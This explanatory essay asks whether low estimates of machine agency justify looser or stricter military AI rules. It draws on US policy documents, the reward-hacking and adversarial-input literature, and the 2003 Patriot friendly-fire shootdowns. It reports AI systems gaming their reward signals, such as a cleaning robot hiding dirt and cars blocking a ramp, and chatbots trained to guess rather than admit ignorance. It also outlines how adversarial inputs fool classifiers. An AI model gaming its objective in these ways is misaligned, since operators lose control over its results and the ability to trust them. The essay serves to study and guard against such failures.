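# Should low estimates of machine agency make military AI rules looser or stricter?

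## What is the argument, and what do agency, autonomy and control mean?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise take human perception or judgment, such as recognising a vehicle in a video feed, steering a munition towards it, ranking targets or drafting a plan of attack. Some of it runs inside weapons and some on computers at headquarters. The main American policy on weapons that use AI is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote as *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another update within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The order started an argument among senators, officials and researchers about how strict the rules should be.

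Part of that argument concerns what sort of thing an AI system is. Many people hold that present systems understand nothing and want nothing, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. Some think that AI is an instrument like any other, that its commander controls it, and that special restrictions mostly get in the way. Others think that a system that doesn't understand its orders needs tighter restrictions than a soldier does.

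### The systems

"AI" is a loose word for different kinds of military system. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a criticism of one kind often doesn't apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. Five kinds matter for the dispute over rules.

Homing munitions carry a sensor and steer themselves to whatever it is set to detect. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for radar transmitters and dives on them. Defensive guns and missiles shoot down incoming threats faster than a crew could. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a radar-guided gun, is the usual example. Among drones, the most autonomous reported case is Russia's V2U. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed it in February 2025. It can reportedly pick out and attack targets with no radio link to an operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s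 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

Decision-support software finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a person to approve. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through the Maven Smart System platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

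Language-model agents do more than recommend actions. They take a goal, break it into steps and carry out those steps, for instance by querying databases or running other programs. The Pentagon's Agent Network project, which began in January 2026, is meant to develop agents for everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, already challenges the distinction between software that advises and a weapon that acts. It argues that the software running the kill chain is itself a weapon system.

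### The tool view

The case for lighter rules, set out as a chain of premises, runs like this:

1. AI systems have no understanding and no intentions.
2. Anything without understanding or intentions is a tool.
3. A tool does only what its user directs.
4. So a commander who uses an AI system fully controls it.
5. So light rules suffice, because the rules that already bind the commander cover whatever the system does.

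The last step depends on a usually unstated assumption that extra approvals, tests and limits exist to guard against a machine departing from its commander's wishes. On that assumption, if no machine can do so, the extra rules cause delay without any benefit.

The chain of reasoning looks sound for a hammer or a rifle. But "directs" in premise 3 can refer either to what the user wants or to whatever the user's settings cause. With a hammer, these are almost always the same. They can differ with a munition set to home on radar signals, which is still following its settings when it hits a radar that the commander would have spared.

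The full argument is a reconstruction. People in public life tend to assert only one or two of its steps, and it matters which ones. In *Military AI*, Probasco and Jang (2025) report that "a dominant interpretation" treats an AI system as merely a tool, and they compare such a system to a hammer. They are reporting on premise 2, and they go on to qualify it.

In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for lawful use of an AI tool lies with the person operating it and the chain of command, "not within the software itself." In that statement, the official did not deny that software understands, claim that operators can always make it behave as they intend, or ask for lighter rules. Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defense under President Joe Biden, took much the same position in November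 2023: "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, quote her while arguing that human control over fast, AI-driven operations may turn out to be an illusion. So officials of both parties share this view about responsibility, and it is compatible with wanting either strict or loose rules.

The strongest official push to remove requirements came in a strategy memo of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered arrangements to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He listed test and evaluation, certification and contracting among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". The memo also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not in statute.

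Hegseth also gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and told it to use models free of company policies that might restrict lawful military applications. Such a clause prevents a supplier from forbidding uses that the law allows, which moves the power to set limits from the supplier to the government. It does not by itself change the law of war or Directive 3000.09. Anthropic soon resisted the policy, refusing to drop two contractual limits, one on lethal autonomous weapons and one on domestic mass surveillance, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

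Hegseth's reason for hurrying fits poorly with the tool view. He argues in the memo that moving too slowly is a greater danger to the department than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the AI field's word for the match between what a system does and what people intend it to do. If a commander fully controlled a system, imperfect alignment would not be a risk. Hegseth accepts that it is one, but judges that falling behind a rival is worse. He therefore reaches a conclusion close to the tool view's by weighing risks, and his argument does not support the claim that commanders fully control AI.

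### The rival inference

The opposite conclusion starts from the same place:

1. AI systems have no understanding and no intentions.
2. Orders are always incomplete, and whoever gives one relies on the recipient to grasp its purpose and to stop when following it would defeat that purpose.
3. A system without understanding cannot do this. It carries out its function on whatever fits its inputs.
4. So people have to supply the missing judgment themselves, by limiting where, when and against what the system operates, by testing it, and by watching it.
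5. So the less a system understands, the narrower its limits should be.

A lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge knows, without being told, that the order does not cover shooting refugees crossing it. According to the rival argument, a commander cannot count on software to recognize such unstated limits.

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, a preprint by the computer scientist Thilo Stadelmann that deals with military uses among others, comes closest to arguing this way. Stadelmann grants that AI can match or beat people on average, but is concerned about how it does so. Training a machine-learning model amounts to fitting a very flexible curve through a set of examples, after which the model returns the most likely answer given those examples. The curve matches reality closely where there are many examples, but it can go almost anywhere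 when there are few, and the model still returns an answer, typically with the same confidence. Stadelmann concludes that a person able to check the result independently must do so, and that people need an active part in the decision, because those who merely supervise get bored and start approving mechanically.

Stadelmann also shows how a respectable error rate can pile up. Take an inspection system that is right about 95% of single images, and an item that takes 30 images to cover. The chance of at least one mistake on the item is

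1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.785,

or 78.5%. The sum assumes that the errors are independent of one another. Errors on neighbouring images of one object probably go together, which would bring the figure down, but the direction of the effect is right, and it matters for any system that makes many small judgments on the way to one large one.

Others start from similar premises and urge caution. Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, calls for a ban on using generative AI, which produces text or images, to control or guide any weapon until engineers can model and predict its "hallucinations" (confident fabrications). The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines, warned in *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) that AI is not yet intelligent or reliable enough for settings where lives are at stake. Heidy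 Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, treats hallucination as inherent in these models and argues that a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also too unreliable for decision support. Similar caution has come from inside the Pentagon. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Craig Martell, formerly the department's chief digital and AI officer, warned that people mistake fluent language for rationality. Martell advised against treating chatbots as if they were human and wanted reliable automatic checks on their output before anyone used it.

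These authors give different reasons for their positions. Cummings argues that the systems are unreliable, a problem engineers can measure and perhaps reduce, and the proposed ban would lapse once they could predict the failures. Stadelmann argues from the way the models work, and would still want an independent human check on a model with an excellent record. A good enough test result can justify relaxing a rule if the worry is reliability, but if the worry is that the model lacks understanding, it can do so only for conditions that resemble the test.

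### Two senses of agency

Machine agency is the degree to which a system has goals of its own and chooses actions to reach them, rather than executing a function. "Goals of its own" can be meant in a strong or a weak sense, and people in this dispute often switch between the two.

On the demanding reading, an agent has intentions and understands what its actions mean. It has beliefs about its situation and acts for reasons. A gunner who fires because she believes the truck ahead carries ammunition is an agent in this sense. Premise 1, which both arguments share, is that no AI system is such an agent.

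On the thin reading, all that matters is whether ascribing goals to a system is a good way to predict what it will do, not whether it really wants anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance, and contrasted it with predicting from a thing's physics and predicting from its design. We predict from design when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because that is what alarm clocks are for. Those two methods are not much use to someone playing against a good chess program, who does better to assume that the program wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will pick a strong move.

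A definition this thin risks counting everything as an agent. Wood and colleagues raise this problem with a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who describe the field as building agents that "do the right thing", where people supply the objective. Wood and colleagues object that, by this definition, a toaster is an agent whenever it makes toast. Dennett's test handles the toaster better, because a timer and a heating element explain everything it does, and assuming that it wants toast doesn't help predict it. The Close-In Weapon System is near the toaster on this scale, since an engineer can predict what it will fire at from the speed and heading of what its radar detects. A language-model agent ordered to plan a resupply route is much further from the toaster. Nobody can work out its next step from its internal numbers, and the practical way to predict it is to ask what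 a planner with that goal would try.

So a person can fully accept premise 1 and still face a system that searches for ways to reach a goal, including ways its user never thought of. Martell's warning also applies here, because anyone who predicts what such a system will do by treating it as a planner may assume it has common sense that it lacks.

Probasco and Jang use a different criterion. They consider a system more than a tool when it has discretion over goals. An alarm clock that rings is a tool. One that advised its owner to find a job with a later start would be a "coach", and a system whose instructions people could not disregard would be an "enforcer". These categories don't depend on whether the clock understands anything. If "tool" means what Probasco and Jang mean by it, premise 2 is false, because a system without understanding can have wide discretion. If "tool" just means "thing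 without understanding", the premise is true by definition, and the argument depends entirely on the claim that a tool does only what its user directs.

### Functional autonomy

Functional autonomy is the ability to carry out a task without further human input, regardless of what the system understands. It varies independently of agency in either sense. According to a background essay from the Hoover Institution (2025), the Close-In Weapon System and the Army's Patriot air-defence missiles can engage targets on their own once a crew activates them, though neither contains any AI in the modern sense. By contrast, Claude inside the Maven system is far more elaborate software, but in its decision-support role it proposes targets and does not engage them.

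Functional autonomy also depends on what people permit. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can run a whole mission by itself. According to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. If the operator's approval were not required, the same drone would be an autonomous weapon. The legal distinction in Directive 3000.09 depends on whether a person or the system selects the target.

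### Authority and control

Formal authority is the right to decide on the use of a system and the duty to answer for it. Effective control is the practical ability to make the system behave as the commander intends. If a ship's rudder jams, the captain still has full authority over the ship but can't steer it.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 defines the chain of command as the line of designated people who exercise authority, direction and control. It separately defines "controllability" as being able to monitor and correct a system, and "steerability" as being able to shape its internal behaviour towards chosen objectives. The memorandum also directs agencies to prioritise research on both. This would be odd if every AI system were controllable simply because it is a tool, although the memorandum does call AI technologies "tools".

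Other governments use terms that refer to either authority or control, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists several of them. NATO's principles call for "clear human responsibility", which concerns authority. A group of 42 states told a United Nations meeting in September 2025 that they want "meaningful human control", which concerns what people can actually do. The Defense Department official who spoke to NOTUS was talking about authority. The tool view requires control, and whether a commander can have a duty to answer for a system without the power to direct it is a separate question.

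### Looser and stricter

Rules are looser when they impose fewer requirements before and during use, and stricter when they impose more. These requirements cover approval, testing, operating limits, supervision and incident reporting. The Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised three ways of loosening the rules when he asked Hegseth, in a letter of 12 June 2026, what would offset the risks if the revised directive sped up fielding, compressed testing, or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over force.

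The Senate Armed Services Committee took the opposite approach that month in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase already in Directive 3000.09, and to design systems so that commanders and operators can exercise ultimate responsibility for the use of force. NOTUS reports that the bill would also make the department report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, and would bar AI from deciding on the use of a nuclear weapon.

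A single policy can be looser in some ways and stricter in others. NSPM-11 directs agencies to speed up procurement, but it also requires standard testing methods and plans for an AI test range. Similarly, a navy might require exhaustive trials before a defensive gun goes to sea, then let it fire without anyone approving each burst because there is no time to get approval when a missile is incoming.

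## How can a system with no intentions do what nobody intended?

The tool view's third premise is that a tool does only what its user directs. This reassures a commander only if it means that a tool does only what its user wants. In that sense the premise is false, because a machine can do things its user doesn't want even if it wants nothing itself.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) writes that operators have effective control of an autonomous system if they can predict how it will behave where they are using it, including when it will fail, and can correct it once it departs from what they intended. Scharre defines a failure as any behaviour that doesn't match the operator's intention. This definition requires only the operator to have intentions, so a thermostat can fail in this sense just as a missile can.

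### An objective that measures the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. The score usually stands in for something developers can't easily measure. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, occurs when the program raises the score without doing the job. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) repeats a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a stand-in is "unhackable" only if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected score on the true objective. This standard is hard to meet, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical overview, calls most practical reward functions hackable to some degree. In one of its examples, a drone rewarded for coverage hovers near its users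 while its battery runs dangerously low.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. The robot can move in four directions, vacuum, or throw a rug over dirt. Its score is based on a sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty. Osei wants the dirt put in the bin, but the score doesn't measure that. Before training anything, Osei compared two hand-written routines on 20 random layouts. A routine that covered any dirt it stood on averaged 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing to the bin. A routine that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the sensor and 3.6 deliveries. Anyone who saw only the sensor readings would have had no reason to prefer the routine that delivered the dirt.

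Osei then trained a small neural network on the sensor score for 500 episodes of 40 steps each. After training, the robot scored 23 but delivered nothing.

The arithmetic alone explains this apparent cheating. The network turns 126 numbers describing the grid into six numbers, one for each action, and the robot takes the action with the highest number. Training strengthened whatever actions had come before a rise in the score. Covering dirt takes a single action, which the robot soon finds by random trial. Delivering it takes a chain of actions, and the delivery itself adds nothing because the sensor count already rises when the dirt leaves the floor.

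Osei's repair was to subtract points whenever the robot covered dirt or ended an episode still holding some, and to mix in recorded examples of honest delivery. After 800 episodes the robot no longer covered anything. It delivered two of the four loads and was holding a third when time ran out. For this grid Osei also proves an exact relation:

rise in sensor score = deliveries + penalised events

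The equation holds because any dirt missing from the sensor's count must be in the bin, under a rug or inside the robot. In the repaired run, it gives 3 = 2 + 1. If a designer could cap the penalised events at K, deliveries would fall short of the rise in the score by at most K.

This is one author's result on one fixed layout, and the guarantee depends on Osei listing every way of gaming the sensor. That is easy with six actions, but nobody could do it for a drone over a city. The repair also depended on keeping the recorded examples in the robot's memory. In an earlier version, new data overwrote them, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards zero.

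The pattern also appears in larger simulations. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one in which a program controls a group of self-driving cars joining a highway and is rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles. The trained cars block the on-ramp, which keeps highway traffic at full speed because no one can merge. A military equivalent might be a target-ranking program rewarded for the number of its proposals that analysts approve. Training would favour the targets analysts approve most readily, whether or not they were good ones.

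Something like this has happened with chatbots, which developers often train by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *Artificial Intelligence and War* (Kuntz, 2025), a report for CSIS, cites a study in which this training increased the number of wrong answers. The raters disliked being told "I don't know", so the chatbot admitted ignorance less often and guessed more.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them new and first-hand. They mostly left out tests that researchers stage to provoke bad behaviour, such as blackmail. Because they chose the cases for being surprising, the collection can't show how often such things happen. It does show that the process behind the failures also produces the successes. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a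 move against the champion Lee Sedol that shocked Go players thought might be the operator's mistake. It turned out to be brilliant. A commander who wants a planner that finds moves no officer would think of has to accept that some of its bad ideas will be equally hard to foresee. (Language models that work around their developers' restrictions raise further questions about agency.)

### Conditions the training left out

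A model with the right objective can still go wrong because of distribution shift, which occurs when conditions differ from those its developers used to train or test it. In terms of the curve-fitting Stadelmann describes, the new cases fall where there were few examples to constrain the curve.

An ordinary test may miss this because developers usually test a model on examples held back from the same collection as its training data, so the test has the same gaps. A high score is good evidence that the model will handle cases that resemble the collection, but no evidence that future cases will resemble it.

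Kuntz gives a hypothetical military example. Analysts train a program to find Russian army camps using photographs of past exercises, all taken in winter when the trees are bare. The real invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves and the tanks are better camouflaged, and the program becomes too inaccurate to help with targeting.

The same kind of mismatch can cause failures in software that doesn't learn. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes a Patriot missile battery that missed an Iraqi Scud in 1991 because its timing became less precise the longer its computer ran. The Scud killed 28 Americans. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to go so long without a restart. The study also cites research by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile defences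 need very different software settings in field tests and in real use, which limits what a successful field test can prove.

Commercial firms have partial remedies: they measure how far new data differs from the training data, and some replace their oldest data on a schedule. Kuntz wants the armed forces to adopt these methods, and suggests that units in fast-changing battles may need to collect data and train a new model on the spot. Stadelmann mentions techniques for flagging unfamiliar inputs, but warns that many existing products lack them, that they need extra computing power and expertise, and that they don't remove the underlying problem.

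A shift often exposes a misleading cue, a feature that accompanied the right answer in training but was not the reason for it. If every training photograph of a camp shows bare branches, a program can lower its error by responding to the branches, and nothing in the fitting process makes it favour the tanks instead.

Stadelmann gives an example in which a language model was told that a surgeon is a boy's father and cannot operate on him, then asked who the surgeon is to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon was his mother. A riddle common on the web has almost the same wording, and its answer is the mother. This was one question to one model, and newer models may well get it right. But it shows why such errors can look so stupid to a person. The riddle's wording had been a reliable cue in nearly every similar text, and the model followed it even though the question contained the answer.

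Sensors can mislead in the same way. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Its satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. Scharre uses the case to show what a person can add. It fits the rival inference well, because Petrov relied on an idea of what an American attack would be for, which no satellite could supply. One success does not show that people in Petrov's position usually get it right.

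### An enemy who picks the inputs

In war, an enemy may also deliberately make a machine behave in ways its operators did not intend. They can set out decoys, send false signals (spoofing), or corrupt the data a model learns from (poisoning). They can also craft an adversarial input, an ordinary-looking input with small changes chosen to produce an error. Kuntz cites a study in which researchers altered a photograph of a university building so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and an image-recognition program labelled it a dinosaur.

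Some arithmetic on a much simplified program shows how that can happen. Suppose it takes 40,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, and adds up the results. A total above zero means "tank". Changing each pixel by 0.01 is practically invisible. If the changes are random they mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about

√40,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.1.

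An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of every change so that they all push the total the same way. It then moves by

40,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 20,

which is 200 times as far. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but over small changes many of them behave enough like one for the method to work. A tester who only added random noise would conclude that this program was very sturdy. The program follows the same formula throughout, and the attacker simply finds inputs for which the formula gives a bad answer.

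An enemy may not need to know anything about a system's software to exploit it. Kuntz imagines an enemy whose missiles always feint to the right before striking during years of tests and exercises, until American algorithms predict it. Just before invading, the enemy reprograms the missiles to feint left. Scharre calls this kind of exploitation of predictable behaviour "behavioural hacking". It creates a problem for his own standard of control, because a system that its operators can predict is also easier for their enemy to predict.

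### Alarms that are mostly false

Some unwanted results need no gaming, shift or deception. Suppose a detector monitors 10,000 radar tracks, of which 10 are hostile. It catches 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average it produces

0.99 × 10 = 9.9 correct alarms

0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9 false alarms

That makes about 110 alarms, of which only about 9% (9.9 / 109.8) are correct, even though the detector is working as specified. An officer who has heard that it is "99% accurate" may wrongly assume that an alarm is almost certainly right.

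This happens because hostile tracks are rare. If half the tracks were hostile, the same detector's alarms would be right 99% of the time. To make 90% of alarms correct with only 10 hostile tracks, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,000. If a second detector of the same quality made mistakes unrelated to the first one's, counting only tracks that both flag would leave about 9.8 correct alarms and one false one, so about 91% would be right. But if sunlight or a decoy fools both detectors at once, the second adds little.

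A military force can move an unchanged detector to a new place and find that most of its alarms are now false. Kuntz describes a similar danger, in which soldiers who have searched villages full of guerrillas label photographs of household items as suspicious or harmless. A program trained on their labels then guides a search through a village with hardly any guerrillas, where tired or frightened troops might treat its warnings as fact.

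A rare failure also becomes more likely to occur when a system has many chances to fail. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, noted after the 2003 invasion of Iraq that Patriot batteries had millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could lead to some shootdowns.

### Machines that react to one another

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. Scharre, drawing on the first official report, writes that an automated program set off the fall by selling a large holding. Its settings ignored price and time, and it completed the sale in 20 minutes instead of the several hours it would normally have taken. Other firms' high-speed trading programs reacted to the selling and to each other, and prices collapsed.

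Researchers and officials have disputed that account. In April 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market through his own trading algorithms, and a senior regulator called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance in orders that helped cause the crash. Independent studies point to several causes. The disagreement has limited bearing on premise 3, because the analyses broadly agree that automated trading made the fall worse, whether the trigger was a clumsy sale, a deliberate deception or both, and the firms running those programs had not set out to crash the market.

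Suppose, as a toy example, that two rival systems each answer the other's last move with 10% more force, a rule that either designer could defend as modest. After 50 responses, the level of force is about 117 times where it began (1.1⁵⁰). At one response a second, this takes less than a minute. Inspecting either system alone would not reveal the danger, because it comes from how the two interact, and rivals don't show each other their software.

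Regulators responded to the crash with "circuit breakers", rules that halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Sudden falls still happened, and exchanges triggered more than 1,000 such halts on one day in August 2015, but the halts limit the damage by giving people time to think. Scharre points out that armed forces have no equivalent of the regulator, since nobody can briefly stop a war while both sides check their programs. Each side would have to build its own circuit breakers and accept any disadvantage from pausing first.

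### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will produce disasters however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next so quickly that there is little time to step in. An organisation can't fully meet the demands of both properties, because tight coupling requires firm central control to stop small faults from spreading fast, while complexity requires freedom for the people on the spot, who understand the equipment.

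The standard illustration is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to release pressure, as it should have, but stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Some of their actions in the meantime were wrong but reasonable given what their instruments showed.

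Scharre applied this theory to autonomous weapons in 2016, when he judged that such weapons generally did not yet exist. He assumed that a weapon usually works and is used lawfully, and asked what happens when it fails. The answer depends on what he calls damage potential, the amount of harm a system can do before somebody corrects it. If a weapon waits for approval before each shot, its crew can stop after the first mistake. A fully autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. If a military has a thousand copies with the same software, the same circumstances could cause the same failure in all of them. This is a reason to limit a weapon's range, running time and ammunition even if it performs better on average than a human crew.

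Scharre's preferred remedy is to combine people and machines, with a person as the fail-safe. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, suggests that such teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm.

Researchers on "high-reliability organisations" disagree with Perrow that such accidents are inevitable. They studied crews such as those of American aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, who run complex and dangerous equipment with excellent safety records. They credit a culture in which people defer to expertise regardless of rank, study their own failures, and move authority up or down as the situation requires. Some scholars have proposed this as a model for handling autonomous weapons.

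The reply seriously weakens the claim that organisation can't make much difference. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because "sooner or later" sets no date, and it gives no failure rate that a commander could weigh against a military advantage. But the high-reliability findings don't apply well to weapons that act alone. According to the research that *Machine Failing* reviews, these crews stay safe partly because experienced people in the front line are allowed to bypass a procedure when it no longer makes sense. A machine without understanding can't do that, and a force that removes the crew loses the people who can. The findings therefore support autonomy under an expert crew more than autonomy that replaces one.

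*Machine Failing* criticises both schools for starting too late, with how a military runs a system after receiving it. One study of military aviation mishaps found that the early concept stage accounts for 70 to 90% of the decisions that affect safety. Contractors write most military software, and the people who will use it often get to comment only at the end, when changes are expensive. The 1991 Patriot failure fits this criticism well because the problem lay between the crews and the people who wrote their software. It was not a mysterious interaction, and a better culture within the battery would not have fixed it. To the extent that accidents arise this way, rules about design and purchasing will prevent more of them than extra supervision in the field.

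### Predictions nobody can yet make

Commanders routinely accept risky equipment, but they usually have some idea of how risky it is. Kuntz's main complaint is that the Defense Department lacks the tools to tell them how risky AI is. Kuntz classifies errors as coming from the training data, the workings of the algorithm or the user's interpretation of the result, and the department has no systematic way to estimate how these will combine in a given operation.

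Kuntz separates accuracy from robustness. A soldier in the field needs to know whether a program is accurate, meaning that it will pick out an enemy tank, and only an enemy tank, in the current battle. Senior commanders must judge robustness, which is whether a program that worked before will work in a future operation whose details nobody knows yet. Individual weapons programmes sometimes have excellent measurements, but Kuntz found no sign of department-wide ones, and considers the Pentagon's official principles, such as "traceable" and "governable", far too general to predict anything. This judgment relies on public information, so classified work could weaken it.

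Kuntz argues that commanders should be able to raise the confidence a program needs before it identifies a target, for instance when they learn that a school party is visiting an enemy base. Kuntz also recommends training soldiers on scenarios that break a program's assumptions. For example, a program that recognises Russian-made tanks perfectly may still be useless if an ally on the same battlefield drives them too. For systems that use reinforcement learning, Kuntz recommends either requiring them to return regularly to a human for instructions or restricting the area and duration of the mission.

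Kuntz's report favours fairly permissive rules about autonomy but strict ones about the evidence needed before AI is used. It argues that the United States urgently needs a large network linking sensors to weapons, perhaps one that can fire autonomously under conditions people have approved beforehand, to deter China from attacking Taiwan. It also rejects a new treaty ban on autonomous weapons that target people. But Kuntz would keep AI out of such networks until the tools for predicting its behaviour exist, and would have the secretary of defense authorise each sensitive use in the rules of engagement before an operation.

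Kuntz also advised against generative AI in sensitive uses for now, but accepted it as an aid to analysts who know its weaknesses. On this view, programs that only suggest candidates can meet a lower standard if people review the suggestions without severe time pressure. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war on Iran and used AI tools to help prioritize targets and assemble strike packages. Whether Claude's part in the first day's targeting falls within Kuntz's exception depends on how long the people checking its list had for each target.

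## What do accident records show?

Armed forces have had decades to learn how weapons that can fire by themselves go wrong. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists several that can select and engage targets under set conditions, including the US Navy's Aegis system and the US Army's Patriot missiles. The most detailed accident reports concern these two, which both defend against aircraft and missiles. The reports show what the machine did, what its crew knew and could do, whether explaining the accident requires assuming the machine had goals, and which safeguard might have worked.

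### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

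The Patriot's computer labelled the jet an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and its missing reply to the identification signal. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available around the world, and a jet beginning its descent met them. Explaining the label doesn't require attributing goals to the Patriot. An engineer who knew the criteria and the jet's speed, height and heading could have predicted the label.

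The crew could have waited, and the board of inquiry thought that the computer would then probably have reclassified the track as the jet's path changed. But the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training hadn't focused on spotting false alarms. They also knew little about what else was in the sky. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own, not that the weapon made the decision.

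Other safeguards had also failed. The Tornado's IFF transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit may not have shown a warning. Planners had routed returning aircraft without accounting for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The board believed that a working encrypted reply alone would have prevented the shot.

Officials and analysts have stressed different causes. US Central Command blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the loss, though other systems might have prevented it.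 These accounts are compatible, because the silent transponder made the jet unidentifiable and the broad criteria then led the system to classify it as a missile.

Narrower criteria look like the most useful safeguard, because they would have worked even with a broken transponder and a hurried crew. They might have missed a real missile with an unusual flight path, but the board still thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

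### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the attempt in *Patriot Wars*. Batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher to ready.

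On 2 April a battery in central Iraq reported an incoming missile. According to a press account of Central Command's findings, collected by the AI Incident Database, the command centre made the same identification. A second battery nearer the front then detected the object and concluded that it was the reported missile. Each report made the other units more confident in the identification.

There was no missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, which crews called "ghost tracks". The batteries were poor checks on each other because one source of error could mislead both.

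The tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired. As the missile neared the supposed target, its seeker switched on and found a Navy F/A-18 instead. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

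This accident is the clearest counterexample in the record to the tool view's third premise. The machine did what its settings and the order required, but the person who gave the order did not want the result. The accident can be explained without machine agency, because an officer lost track of how two settings combined. Separate commands for readying and releasing a launcher would have removed this source of error.

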